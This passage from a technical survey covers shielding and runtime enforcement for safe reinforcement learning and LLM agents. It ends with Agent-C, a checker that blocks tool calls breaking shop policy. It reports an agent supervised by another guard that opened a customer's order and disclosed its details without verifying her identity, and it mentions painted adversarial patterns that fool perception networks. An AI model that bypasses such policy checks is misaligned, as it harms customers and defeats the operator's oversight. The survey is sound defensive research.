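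*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines this idea with risk budgets that the agent distributes over possible next states. With the chosen confidence, every policy that keeps to its budgets stays within the overall risk limit in the real environment, both during and after training. Under mild conditions, the shield also permits every policy that is safe for all members of the set. It can still block a policy that is safe in the real environment if that policy is unsafe for another member of the set.

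The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with an overall confidence of 95%. A program first sampled every action in every state of a simulator, up to 20,000 times. The robust shields met their safety thresholds at every sample size where they existed. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the sets so large that no shield could meet the threshold. Shields built on plain estimates, without intervals, often earned high rewards but frequently missed the threshold when samples were small or moderate. As the samples grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield with the true probabilities. The safety measurements are weaker evidence than the proof because each came from only 15 episodes.

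The shield protects the agent's training but not the sampling before it. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but collecting the samples with a real car would require someone to try accelerating in front of the wall hundreds of times.

### Learning from old records

Sometimes the data already exists, for example in the logs of an older controller. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from such a fixed dataset. A learning algorithm then searches for a policy that improves on the old controller without using blocked actions. They assume the designer knows the graph and which states are unsafe, and they use Hoeffding's inequality to compute an interval for each transition probability.

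The guarantee applies to single actions. At the 90% confidence level used in the tests, every allowed action leaves the agent a way to continue that keeps the risk within the limit. As with other shields of this type, the permitted risks can add up over a run. The theorem also requires every state to have at least one acceptable action. If a state has none, the shield allows the actions closest to the limit, and the theorem no longer applies.

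This fallback was probably common in their largest test, a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states and a risk limit of 1%. Even if each action had only two possible outcomes, narrowing every interval to within one percentage point would take more than 80,000 observations of every action in every state. Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times, and in Pac-Man the ten worst runs with a shield still did better on average than the full set of runs without one, at every dataset size. In the three smaller benchmarks too, the shield helped most when data was scarce. These results are good reasons to use such a shield, but they are not evidence for its guarantee.

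### Learning while the shield is running

An agent without logs or a suitable simulator has to collect its data in the real environment, where safety violations have real consequences. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that improves the shield and the policy together. The MDP's transition graph is given, and its transition probabilities are unknown but fixed. After every 1,000 episodes, the method updates its intervals for these probabilities and recomputes the shield. The shield then allows actions with a worst-case risk of at most 5% over the next 100 steps, or the least risky ones if no action qualifies.

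A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. If the agent has never tried an action, the action's interval is wide and its worst-case risk is high, so the shield blocks it and the interval stays wide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose at random among all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of steps. This lets the agent collect the missing data, but the shield can't guarantee safety during training if the agent may ignore it. Their default way of updating the intervals also has no guarantee for a finite amount of data, although it converges to the true probabilities if the agent tries every action often enough.

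In five small environments, with 100 repetitions each, the learned shields mostly allowed about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true model. In one task, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well. After training, the unshielded policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes and the policy with a learned shield in 3.9%, but the learned shield cut the average reward from 30.4 to 8.3. A shield with the true probabilities allowed an average reward of 19.9 at a crash rate of 4.5%, so not knowing the model accounted for much of the lost reward.

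Pessimism about unknown probabilities didn't always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, despite the 5% limit. The agent had found an imperfect route early and taken it often, which narrowed the probability intervals for that route. Unexplored routes had wide intervals and so looked more dangerous, and the shield kept the agent on the route it knew. Updating the shield more often could also make the agent less safe. In a task where the agent had to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%.

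The horizon can matter as much as the probabilities. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the final policy took the risky road and ended in an unsafe state 40.1% of the time. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it always took the safe road.

### When the shield relies on a learned estimate of risk

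Two other methods don't need the graph. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a task policy to earn rewards and a backup policy to avoid violations. The shield allows the task policy's action at step $t$ only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup policy acts. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the risk of a dangerous action becomes detectable within a known number of steps. The short-horizon shields in the road task did not allow for this delay.

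What they can guarantee depends on how the shield obtains the risk:

- If it knows the true probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training.
- If it estimates a model from counts, the guarantee holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action often enough. For a horizon of 100 steps, an error of 1% and 400 states, the formula gives 40 billion visits to each action in each state, before a constant and a logarithm.
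- If it learns the risk directly without a model, the guarantee holds only when learning has converged.

Their central theorem states that the total risk stays below $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy's risk is below $\varepsilon$ at the start and the limits $\varepsilon_t$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$. These conditions seem slightly too weak. Let $\varepsilon$ be 10% and allow 1% in each of ten steps. Suppose the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 9%, and in each later step the agent can choose between a harmless action and one with a risk of 0.9%. The backup policy takes the first step, and the shield then allows the risky action nine times, for a total of

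$$1 - 0.91 \cdot 0.991^9 \approx 0.16$$

The step limits bound only the risk that the agent adds to the backup policy's own risk. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a version that subtracts each step's immediate risk from a running budget. In this example, that version keeps the total just below 10%.

In tests on small environments, the versions that had to learn the risk almost always reached the required level of safety, with exceptions mainly in the larger state spaces. But the measurements came from the last 100 training episodes, so they don't show how safe the agent was earlier in training. A version for video games learns its model with a neural network. On the Atari game Seaquest, it earned more reward than the other methods tested and had few violations, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that network.

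Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, extend risk budgets to environments without any model. A neural network, the critic, learns to estimate the lowest future cost that is achievable after each action. If the agent's choices would exceed its budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic considers safest. If the critic is never wrong by more than $\Delta$, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which costs count less with each step into the future, then

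$$\text{expected cost} \leq \text{budget} + \frac{2\Delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

This inequality holds throughout training, but the bound is loose while the critic is inaccurate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the last term is 20. The cost limit in one of their simulated robot tasks was 10, so the bound would be three times the limit. Nobody can measure $\Delta$ directly, because that would require knowing the true lowest costs. The bound applies to the average cost, so individual runs may exceed it.

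The method did better in practice than its bound suggests. In two robot tasks with a speed limit, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and in two others it did so after a few steps. The method was less reliable in two tasks where the robot has to reach a goal past hazards, though still much safer than most competing algorithms. Each result comes from three runs.

### Proving the shield before the numbers are known

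An engineer often knows which equations govern a system but not the numbers in them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem prover to prove before deployment that a shield is safe for any numbers within given bounds. During operation, the system only has to narrow those bounds.

Their main example is a train that must stop before a certain point. When the controller commands an acceleration $u$, the train actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline{\theta}$, $\varphi$ is at most $\bar{\varphi}$, and the strongest braking command is $B$, the train can count on a deceleration of $\underline{\theta} B - \bar{\varphi}$. At speed $v$ it therefore needs a distance of

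$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta} B - \bar{\varphi})}$$

For instance, a train travelling at 40 metres per second with $B = 1$ metre per second squared needs 1,143 metres to stop if $\underline{\theta} = 0.8$ and $\bar{\varphi} = 0.1$. If measurements raise $\underline{\theta}$ to 0.95 and lower $\bar{\varphi}$ to 0.05, it needs 889 metres, and the shield lets it brake 254 metres later. Feng and colleagues require that better bounds can only enlarge the set of safe states, so an update never makes the train's current state unsafe.

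The unknown can also be a function, such as the slope of the track. If the slope changes by at most a known amount per metre, a measurement in one place also bounds the slope nearby. Suppose a measurement shows that the slope adds at most 0.1 metres per second squared to the train's acceleration, and this figure can change by at most 0.001 per metre. Two hundred metres further on, the slope adds at most 0.3. The bound loosens with distance until the next measurement.

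Since measurements contain random noise, any bound derived from them may be wrong with a small probability. The engineer defines a family of permitted ways to combine measurements and proves that each is statistically sound. An agent can then learn which one to use and how to allocate its permitted probability of error. The guarantee is probabilistic but applies from the first step. It requires the engineer to supply the size of the noise and equations of the right form. If brakes lose force when hot and the equations don't account for this, measurements on cold brakes will produce a bound that is too optimistic.

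### Safe from the first step, or eventually

The methods promise safety from different points in time:

| Method | Assumed knowledge | Guarantee | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | graph or minimum probability, samples of every action | total risk within the limit, with chosen confidence | start of training, after sampling |
| Galesloot and colleagues | graph, dataset | each allowed action leaves an acceptable continuation, with chosen confidence | deployment, if every state has an acceptable action |
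| Brorholt and colleagues | graph | none for the default intervals | – |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, without a given model | horizon within which danger shows | risk limit for each step | after enough visits, or at convergence |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | none | average cost within budget plus an error term | start of training, with an error term of unknown size |
| Feng and colleagues | form of the equations, size of the noise | safety with a chosen probability of error | first step |

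Methods that assume less give guarantees that are weaker or take effect later. Only the methods in the first and last rows meaningfully limit the risk during training, and the first requires someone to have sampled every action beforehand. An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't be sure that its first action is safe, however good its statistics are.

Some systems may not meet even the assumptions in the last row. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey of methods that correct a system while it runs, gives the example of a robot that has to touch people. Its designers may find it hard to approximate the physics with a neural network, or to define safety mathematically.

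### Deriving the assumption and watching it

Introspective environment modelling, the verified AI programme's own proposal, starts from the proof instead of the data. Designers look for the weakest assumption about the environment under which $\Phi$ holds, and the running system monitors whether that assumption holds. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a human supervisor should also be able to understand the assumption, so that the system can explain why it may be unable to keep its guarantee. Designers may therefore have to settle for a stronger assumption that is easier to monitor or explain.

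For the car that drives towards a wall, the weakest assumption is easy to find. Without slips, a car that brakes at every step needs $1 + v(v-1)/2$ metres, so it has

$$k = d - 1 - \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

metres to spare. If it brakes from now on, it avoids the wall exactly when it slips at most $k$ times before stopping. The car can monitor this by comparing the distance it covers in each step with its speed. At $d = 4$ and $v = 2$, it has 2 metres to spare. Holding its speed would reduce $k$ to zero, and the proof would then depend on a road with no slips at all.

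This approach also leaves less to learn. The proof depends on how often the car slips, not on the colour of the wall, so engineers should collect data on slips. The white paper recommends gathering such data actively, in simulators as well as in the real world.

Most systems are too complicated for a formula like this, so researchers have tried to infer assumptions automatically. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) describes a program that runs a model on random inputs and labels each input good or bad, depending on whether the output meets the requirement. It then proposes a formula that separates the good inputs from the bad ones, searches for counterexamples and revises the formula. The resulting formula may fit only the good inputs that the program tested. For the car, "no slips at any speed" would be such an assumption, since it is sufficient but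 excludes many roads on which the car would be safe.

*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of an environment assumption as a trade-off between soundness and informativeness. An assumption is sound if it rules out every violation, and more informative if it rules out fewer harmless inputs. The paper's method can favour either. On an industrial model, it found assumptions close enough to engineers' handwritten ones to be useful in practice.

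### When the warning comes too late

A monitor can only report a violated assumption after the violation. If the car holds its speed at $d = 4$ and slips, the monitor detects the slip at $d = 1$ and $v = 2$, when no action can prevent the crash. Braking still reduces the speed of the impact from 2 to 1. The monitor can also warn a passenger, record what happened and stop other cars from using the same shield on that road. These responses are useful, but they do not restore the guarantee.

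If the car must be safe in the worst case, switching from the permissive dry-road shield to the slippery-road shield after the first slip gains nothing. The car must be able to survive the first slip and any number of further ones, which at each speed requires exactly the same distance from the wall as using the slippery-road shield from the beginning. Monitoring helps if the car can measure something that changes before the danger arrives, such as the temperature of the road, or if the designer can justify assuming that a first slip won't be followed immediately by another.

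Engineers can still use a late warning to correct the model. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes a process in which monitors report what caused a violation and a program adds new environment assumptions to the specification. If the program can't resolve the conflict, it prompts the user to do so. But the environment can still violate an added assumption. If the program adds "the car doesn't slip", the proof is valid again but no longer covers the slippery road that caused the violation.

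### When the environment changes

Confidence bounds rely on the future resembling the data. Suppose the car drives 300 steps in summer without slipping, then winter comes and the slip probability $p$ rises to 10%. If the car slips ten times in the next 100 steps, the combined record is ten slips in 400 steps. The usual calculation then gives an upper bound of just over 4% with 95% confidence, which is less than half the true value, and more summer data would have made the bound even lower.

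Using only the last 100 steps gives an upper bound of about 16%, which does include the true value. But in good weather, 100 steps without a slip show only that $p$ is at most 3%, and with that bound the shield would never let the car hold its speed at $d = 4$ under a risk limit of 1%. How much of the record to discard depends on how fast the road can change, which can't be determined in advance from the slip record alone.

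A robust MDP offers some protection against change, because the adversary may choose a different distribution at every step. Its guarantee therefore holds as long as the true distributions stay within the sets the adversary chooses from. Sets learned from summer data don't cover winter conditions, but a designer who expects ice can let $p$ range from 0 to 10% from the start. The worst-case risk of holding at $d = 4$ is then 19%, so a shield with a limit of 1% makes the car brake there all year round.

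## Can a guarantee hold when the system perceives the world through a neural network?

A shield looks up the system's current state and allows the actions listed for it, so it needs to be given the correct state. Suppose the invented car that drives towards a wall measures its distance with a camera and a neural network. It moves at 2 metres per step and the wall is 3 metres away, but the network reports 6. A car 6 metres from the wall may hold its speed, so the shield allows it. The car ends up 1 metre from the wall, where braking can no longer prevent a crash. The shield's proof is still valid, but it assumes that the reported distance is correct.

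One remedy would be to prove that the network's reports are always true, which requires defining what makes a report true. This is possible for the distance to the wall, which anybody can measure with a tape, but not for a report such as "pedestrian ahead", because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* concedes that it may be impossible to write a specification for tasks that involve a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person.

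### Specifying the car instead of the network

As with the braking system, the white paper proposes specifying the behaviour of the whole car without specifying the network exactly. A minimum distance is easy to require because it can be defined without reference to images.

Proving that the car meets the requirement is harder, because the requirement concerns the true distance, while the car brakes in response to the distance the network reports. If the model lets the network report anything at any time, it includes a network that reports a clear road for every image, and nobody can prove that a car relying on such a network is safe. The proof therefore needs a limit on how far the reported distance can differ from the true one. The white paper suggests that a "likely specification", inferred from observed behaviour, could be enough for testing the network, but if a proof relies on that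 specification, any doubt about it also applies to the conclusion.

The remaining question is how often, and under which conditions, the network misses a pedestrian. Answering it is easier than defining a pedestrian in pixels, which is no longer necessary. Counting the misses requires images whose correct labels are known. A simulator can supply them because it places the objects itself. People have to label real photographs, so what counts as a pedestrian in those images depends on the labellers' agreement.

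### Acting on a set of possible states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent doesn't see the state. In state $s$ it receives an observation $z$ with probability $O(z \mid s)$, and it has to infer which state it might be in from its observations and past actions. For the car, $z$ is the neural network's output.

Suppose the car knows its speed exactly and the network's distance estimate is never wrong by more than 1 metre. The car moves at 2 metres per step, and the network's estimate is 4 metres, so the true distance is 3, 4 or 5. Holding the speed is safe at 4 and 5 but leads to a crash at 3. Because the car can't tell these distances apart, the shield has to block holding the speed. For the guarantee to hold, the shield must block every action that is unsafe in any state the car might be in.

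After the car brakes, its speed is 1 and its distance is 2, 3 or 4. If the network now reports 2, the report alone would allow 1, 2 or 3, but the car can't be at 1, so only 2 and 3 remain. At 1 metre the car would have to brake again. At 2 or 3 it may hold its speed, so remembering the past has made the shield more permissive. In general, after action $a$ and observation $z$, the set $B$ of possible states becomes

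$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0 \,\}$$

When the system could be in any of several states, each state may have a safe action even though no single action is safe in all of them. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop must swerve left if the obstacle is in the right-hand lane, and right if it is in the left-hand lane. If the car's perception system can't determine which lane the obstacle is in, neither action is safe in both states. A shield must keep the car from getting into this position, so the algorithm that works backwards from unsafe states has to work backwards from unsafe sets of states instead. A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ such sets to consider, which for 50 states is about $10^{15}$, although usually only some of them can arise.

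The update depends only on whether each probability is zero. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) use this fact to build shields from a partial model, which lists the possible transitions without their probabilities. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the model can include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do.

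They tested their shields in six small grid worlds. In one, a rover with noisy position and battery readings must reach the far corner without running out of energy. In another, the agent must escape a faster robot that it can see only at close range, though it can use a turn to scan the whole grid. At one point, the shield blocked two directions because the robot might have been there, and the agent chose to scan, which shrank the set of possible states.

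Averaged over the six tasks, the unshielded agent broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and it still did so 1,023 times after training. The shielded agent never broke the rule, which follows from the proof because the shield's model matched the simulator. When Carr and colleagues switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, they counted 1,867 violations during training, compared with 27 when they phased it out. The observations came from simple rules of the grid worlds, such as "the agent sees one cell in each direction", not from a network that interprets images.

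### Dividing the shield into parts

Because the number of sets grows so quickly, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, compute several small shields instead of one large one. For example, they divide a grid into quadrants and compute a shield for each. At run time, each shield tracks the possible states in its quadrant, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

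The shields for different parts work together only if each has a safe action in every state in which the agent may arrive from a neighbouring part. The method therefore adds those states to each part's starting states. Suppose, for example, that one shield covers the car's road at distances of 4 metres or more and another covers the rest. At 6 metres and a speed of 2, accelerating takes the car to 3 metres at a speed of 3. A shield responsible only for the far part could allow this because it isn't a crash, but every action the near shield could then choose from leads to one.

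Four of the test models show the effect on computing time:

| Task | States | One shield | Several shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 by 16 grid | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Evade, 8 by 8 grid | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 10 by 10 grid | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 by 16 grid | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The model sizes that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu publish don't support their claim that their method handles environments a hundred times larger than earlier ones. The largest model they list as solved whole has 10,368 states, and the largest solved in parts has 49,235, about five times as many, though they give no total size for another model. Agents with divided shields committed no violations, but they succeeded in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both reached 95%. The researchers chose every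 division by hand but suggest that a program could find one by searching for weakly connected regions of the model.

These methods need a model in which some reports are impossible in some states. If a network can report any distance, however rarely, whatever the true distance is, then $O(z \mid s')$ is never zero and no report rules out any state. On a benchmark in which a network guides a taxiing aircraft, a shield of this kind found no safe way to start and blocked almost every run at the first step. To do better, a shield needs information about how large the network's errors are or how often they occur.

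### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits the network's error under stated conditions. A contract for the car could be that, in daylight and with a clean lens, the reported distance exceeds the true distance by at most $e$ metres. The shield then subtracts $e$ from every report. At a speed of 2, it lets the car hold its speed only if the reported distance is at least $4 + e$ metres, instead of 4. A closed-loop proof can treat the error as a disturbance of limited size, much as the invented line-following robot stayed near its line even though the tool could bound its network's output only to within 0.05.

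The requirement on the whole car helps to choose the contract by showing which errors matter. At a speed of 2, the shield allows only braking when the wall is 2 or 3 metres away, braking or holding between 4 and 6 metres, and all three actions from 7 metres. The network is accurate enough if every action that is safe at the reported distance is also safe at the true one. If the network reports 2 metres when the wall is 6 metres away, the car only brakes too early, but a report of 4 metres when the wall is 3 metres away can cause a crash. Training the network for the smallest average error would penalise the first mistake much more, because it is off by 4 metres rather than 1.

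The contract still covers every image that the camera could take under the stated conditions, and no verifier can enumerate those images. Engineers can test the contract on labelled images, but even a violation rate of 1% per image would give no useful bound for an hour of driving. The car also has to detect when the conditions no longer hold. A light sensor can detect dusk, but detecting a dirty lens may require another learned component with its own contract.

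### Sets that contain the truth

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a network's single answer into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It needs calibration images that the network did not see in training and whose correct answers are known.

For instance, the method might compute the error in the reported distance for each of 99 calibration images, sort the errors and pick the 90th smallest, say 1.2 metres. For every new image, it then outputs all distances within 1.2 metres of the reported one. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted together. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, and in those cases the set contains the true distance.

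In general, let $C_\alpha(o)$ be the set for image $o$, and let $\alpha$ be the acceptable rate of misses. The guarantee, called coverage, is

$$\Pr\bigl[s_{\text{new}} \in C_\alpha(o_{\text{new}})\bigr] \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where $s_{\text{new}}$ is the true state. The proof requires nothing of the network, because a poor network simply gets larger sets. It does require the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change how likely they are. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition.

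In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use these sets for shielding. They compute an ordinary shield that assumes perfect perception, then allow an action only if that shield allows it for every state in the predicted set. They tested this on a simulated robot, standing in for an aircraft, that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A network classifies each camera image as one of 15 states, each combining one of five positions with one of three headings. They collected 5,500 images and used 15% of them for calibration.

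A run failed if the robot left the taxiway or turned too far, and got stuck if the shield allowed no action. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% and 99.5% made failures rarer but enlarged the sets, and the robot was very likely to get stuck at these higher levels. It got stuck less often at 95%, where it also completed more runs than with a shield that relied on the network's single answer. The single-answer shield always allowed at least one action but generally led to more failures.

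### Why average coverage is not enough

In their abstract, Scarbro and colleagues claim local safety, meaning that each allowed action probably leaves a safe way to continue. In the paper, they leave proving this for a running system, and proving any limit on the total risk of a run, to future work. The difficulty is that the calibration images may not be exchangeable with the images the robot sees in operation. They took the calibration images with the robot placed at random on the taxiway, but in operation its position depends on its earlier actions, which the shield can change. If the shield often sends the robot to the edge of the taxiway, the robot will see many edge images that were rare in the calibration data. Recalibrating on images from shielded runs changes the shield, which changes the images again. They propose repeating this cycle but haven't shown that it ends in a guarantee.

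Even with exchangeable images, coverage is an average. Suppose 90% of the car's calibration images show a distant wall and 10% a near one. If the sets always contain the true distance when the wall is far and never when it is near, coverage is exactly 90%, but the sets are wrong whenever the car has to brake.

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over calibration sets, so an unlucky sample of 99 images can leave the real coverage below 90%. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee that holds, with high confidence, for the particular calibration set in use. Its method enlarges the region around each detected obstacle by a calibrated amount before a safety controller steers the robot past it.

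Finally, the chance of at least one miss grows over a run, just as the permitted risks of a probabilistic shield add up. If each set independently has a 5% chance of missing the truth, the chance that every set in a 30-step run contains it is only about 21%.

### Error rates for each state

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid part of this problem by estimating a separate error rate for every true state. If the network mistakes a near wall for a distant one in 10% of cases, that rate doesn't change when the car visits near walls more often. They use labelled images to compute a confidence interval for the probability of each report in each state. All the intervals contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence $\lambda$. They assume the system's movements are known exactly.

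The shield keeps track of a belief, a probability for each state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every report. As the error rates are known only as intervals, the belief is also a range. In an example from the paper, the system is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability $b$ of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a report that has a probability $w_1$ between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and $w_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is

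$$b' = \frac{b\,w_1}{b\,w_1 + (1 - b)\,w_2}$$

The lowest possible value is $0.28/0.52$, or about 54%, and the highest is $0.54/0.62$, or about 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires at least a 60% probability of safety has to block it.

With more states, the exact range quickly becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield encloses it in a larger, simpler set, as a reachability tool does with physical states. It allows an action only if the action is safe with a probability of at least $\beta$ under every belief in the set. If a safe action keeps the system in its safe region with a probability of at least $\gamma$, then

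$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Bigl[\Pr[\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}] \geq (\beta\gamma)^H\Bigr] \geq \lambda$$

The outer probability accounts for randomness in the labelled sample, and the inner one for what happens in a run. Unlike the conformal shield, this gives a guarantee for the closed loop, but the guarantee weakens quickly over a run. In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 1 and the highest $\beta$ was 0.95. Over the 20 steps of the taxiing task, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is then only 36%. Raising it to 99% would require a $\beta$ of about 0.9995, and few actions would pass.

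Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields over 200 runs each. TaxiNet is an aircraft-taxiing task with error rates taken from a real perception network. Obstacle is a grid in which 50 states produce only three different observations, with invented error rates. The figures are for the setting of each shield that gave the fewest failures:

| Shield | TaxiNet, failed | TaxiNet, stuck | Obstacle, failed | Obstacle, stuck |
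|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Single belief, no intervals | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| Full range of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Only the shield in the last row has the guarantee. It failed less often than the single-belief shield in both tasks, which suggests that the intervals are worth computing. The one-point difference from the sampled version on TaxiNet is too small to be meaningful with 200 runs. On a version of TaxiNet with different perception data, a conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%, while the full-range shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

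An aircraft that leaves the taxiway in a quarter of its 20-step runs is too unsafe for passengers. The failures come more from the network than from the shield, because the network's outputs often leave several states plausible. When Scarbro and Mangal tested a task in which a pole balances on a cart and each observation nearly identifies the state, every shield they could run, including the simplest, completed 97% to 99% of runs safely. They couldn't run the full-range shield on this task because 82 states were too many for it.

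### What breaks the bounds

The intervals protect against a change in how often the system visits each state, but unfamiliar conditions such as fog change the error rates themselves. Scarbro and Mangal present the intervals as a partial defence against this too. That defence is weak, because an interval's width reflects the amount of data and not the variety of weather. If the network errs on 30 of 300 images of a near wall, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 14%. With 300 errors in 3,000 images, it runs from about 9% to 11%. If fog raises the rate to 30%, both intervals are wrong, and the one based on more data is further from the true rate. Conformal sets fail for a similar reason, since foggy images are not exchangeable with clear ones.

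**Correlated errors.** A POMDP treats each report as new evidence that depends only on the current state. Suppose a network reports "clear" in 10% of images when a wall is near and in 90% when it is far, and a stationary car starts with a 50% probability that the wall is near. After one "clear", that probability is 10%. After three, Bayes' rule gives 0.14%. But if low sun caused the first mistake, it will probably cause the next two. If errors always persist like this, three reports give no more information than one, and the probability should still be 10%. A shield with $\beta = 0.95$ would have let the car drive on after the second report. Putting an interval around the 10% error rate doesn't help, because once low sun has caused one error, the chance of another is close to 100%, far outside any such interval.

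This problem does not affect a contract that holds for every image, because there are no errors beyond the contract's limit that could be correlated. It also does not affect a shield based on sets of possible states, because such a shield does not depend on how often a report occurs.

Error rates measured on untampered images may not hold under deliberate attack. An attacker who finds a pattern that makes the network report "clear" can paint it on the wall, and the error rate there may rise to 100%. Scarbro and Mangal also tested "adversarial" perception, in which an optimiser picks the most harmful error rates, but only from within the intervals, so the test doesn't cover this attacker. Local robustness proofs rule out errors caused by small changes to particular images, but paint can change many pixels by a large amount, so they don't cover it either. A shield that tracks possible states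 withstands the attack if its model includes "clear" as a possible report in front of a wall. If the attacker can produce any report in any state, the model has to include every report in every state, and the shield must then treat the car as if it had no camera.

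## Can verified guarantees reach language-model agents and general-purpose AI?

Nobody can define a harmful sentence mathematically, just as nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. But a language model working as an agent has to write a tool call to look up an order or pay a refund. The call names a function in another program and supplies its arguments. The calls and their results form a sequence of events, and a rule such as "identify the customer before opening an order" concerns only that sequence. A program can therefore check each call against such a rule before carrying it out, much as a post-shield checks an action, without analysing the model or the conversation.

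### One rule in Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which enforces such rules with an SMT solver. One of their examples is an online shop whose policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's user ID, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. A developer writes the rule in a small specification language, and Agent-C translates it into logic. Slightly simplified, the rule for opening an order $o$ at step $t$ is

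$$\text{open}(t, o) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' < t:\ \text{lookup}(t') \wedge \text{result}(t') = \text{owner}(o)$$

At some earlier step $t'$, the agent must have looked up a user by email address, and the lookup must have returned the owner of this order.

In one test case, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. Suppose the model immediately writes a call that opens the order. Agent-C reads the function name and order number, and queries the shop's database for the order's owner. It then adds the proposed call to the record of earlier events and passes the record and the rule to the solver. The record contains no lookup, and no later event can change that, so the solver finds no way to satisfy the rule.

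Agent-C deletes the call, makes the model less likely to write it again, and lets the model continue. If the model then looks up Li's email address, Agent-C allows that call. The lookup returns her user ID, which matches the order's owner, so the model can open the order on its next attempt. If the model keeps proposing forbidden calls until its retries run out, Agent-C records an error message and carries out none of them. In the same test case, an agent supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against a written policy, opened the order at once and disclosed its details.

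To delete only part of a call, Agent-C needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Commercial developers don't reveal these, so Agent-C has to request the whole call again from their models. Both versions enforce the same rules, but requesting the whole call again is less efficient, and on the small open model Qwen3-8B it lowered the share of retail tasks completed from 42% to 37%.

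Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through leaves at least one continuation that satisfies all the rules, and that every session that ends normally has obeyed them. A session can also end in an error state, with a required action not yet done. The proof assumes that no other program changes the shop's data in the meantime. This is the guarantee's environment model $E$. It's much easier to supply than a model of traffic because most of it is a database that the software can read directly.

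### What stands behind full conformance

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They measured conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and utility, the share in which it broke no rule and completed the task.

| Model | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
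|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
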